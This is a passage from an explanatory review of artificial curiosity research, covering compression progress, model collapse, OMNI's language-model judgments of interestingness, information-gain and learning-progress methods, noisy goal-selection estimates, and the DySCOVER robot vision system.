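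Herrmann and Schmidhuber are interested in systems that generate their own training data, learn from it and then generate more. A naive version of this leads to model collapse, in which the model deteriorates as it trains on its own output. The system has to select what is worth learning from, preferably before using computing power to train on it.

One option is to ask a language model which tasks are interesting, as the OMNI framework does. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice, because language models have absorbed human ideas of what is worth learning. But what helps a person learn may not help a machine. A language model also has no special access to the limits of its own compression, so it judges the data as an outside observer would. OMNI therefore uses the notion of interestingness without measuring progress, and its success is not evidence for Schmidhuber's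 theory.

Two 2025 papers by Herrmann and colleagues stay closer to the theory because they measure information gain. One measures it over hidden variables inside the model, and the other over the model's predictions of existing data. The second resembles compression progress, where a new observation can be valuable because it helps explain old ones. But gaining information can still make the predictions worse.

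Jiang and colleagues tested learning progress more directly by steering training towards the sources whose loss was falling fastest. But their model chose among existing collections of text and did not have to act to find something new, which is the harder part of curiosity.

An agent can also use learning progress to choose its own goals, by measuring how quickly its success rate on each one is rising. If its success rate has stayed at 0% on one goal, risen from 40% to 60% on another and stayed at 98% on a third, it should practise the second. But measured success rates are noisy. If the agent's true success rate on a goal stays at 50%, its measured rate will typically change by about 16 percentage points by chance between one set of 20 attempts and the next. Measuring progress on 10,000 goals this way would take 400,000 attempts, and many of the early estimates would be out of date by the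 end. An agent with so many goals has to predict its progress on most of them from its experience with similar ones.

Robotics researchers are still building on the older rewards. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes DySCOVER, a robot system whose world model supplies a curiosity signal, and lists VIME, disagreement and Plan2Explore among its predecessors. The signal guides the robot towards experiences that should improve its vision. The paper mainly measures success by how well the vision model reconstructs images it has not seen before. This tests whether curiosity gathers useful training data, but not which of the ideal quantities the signal approximates.
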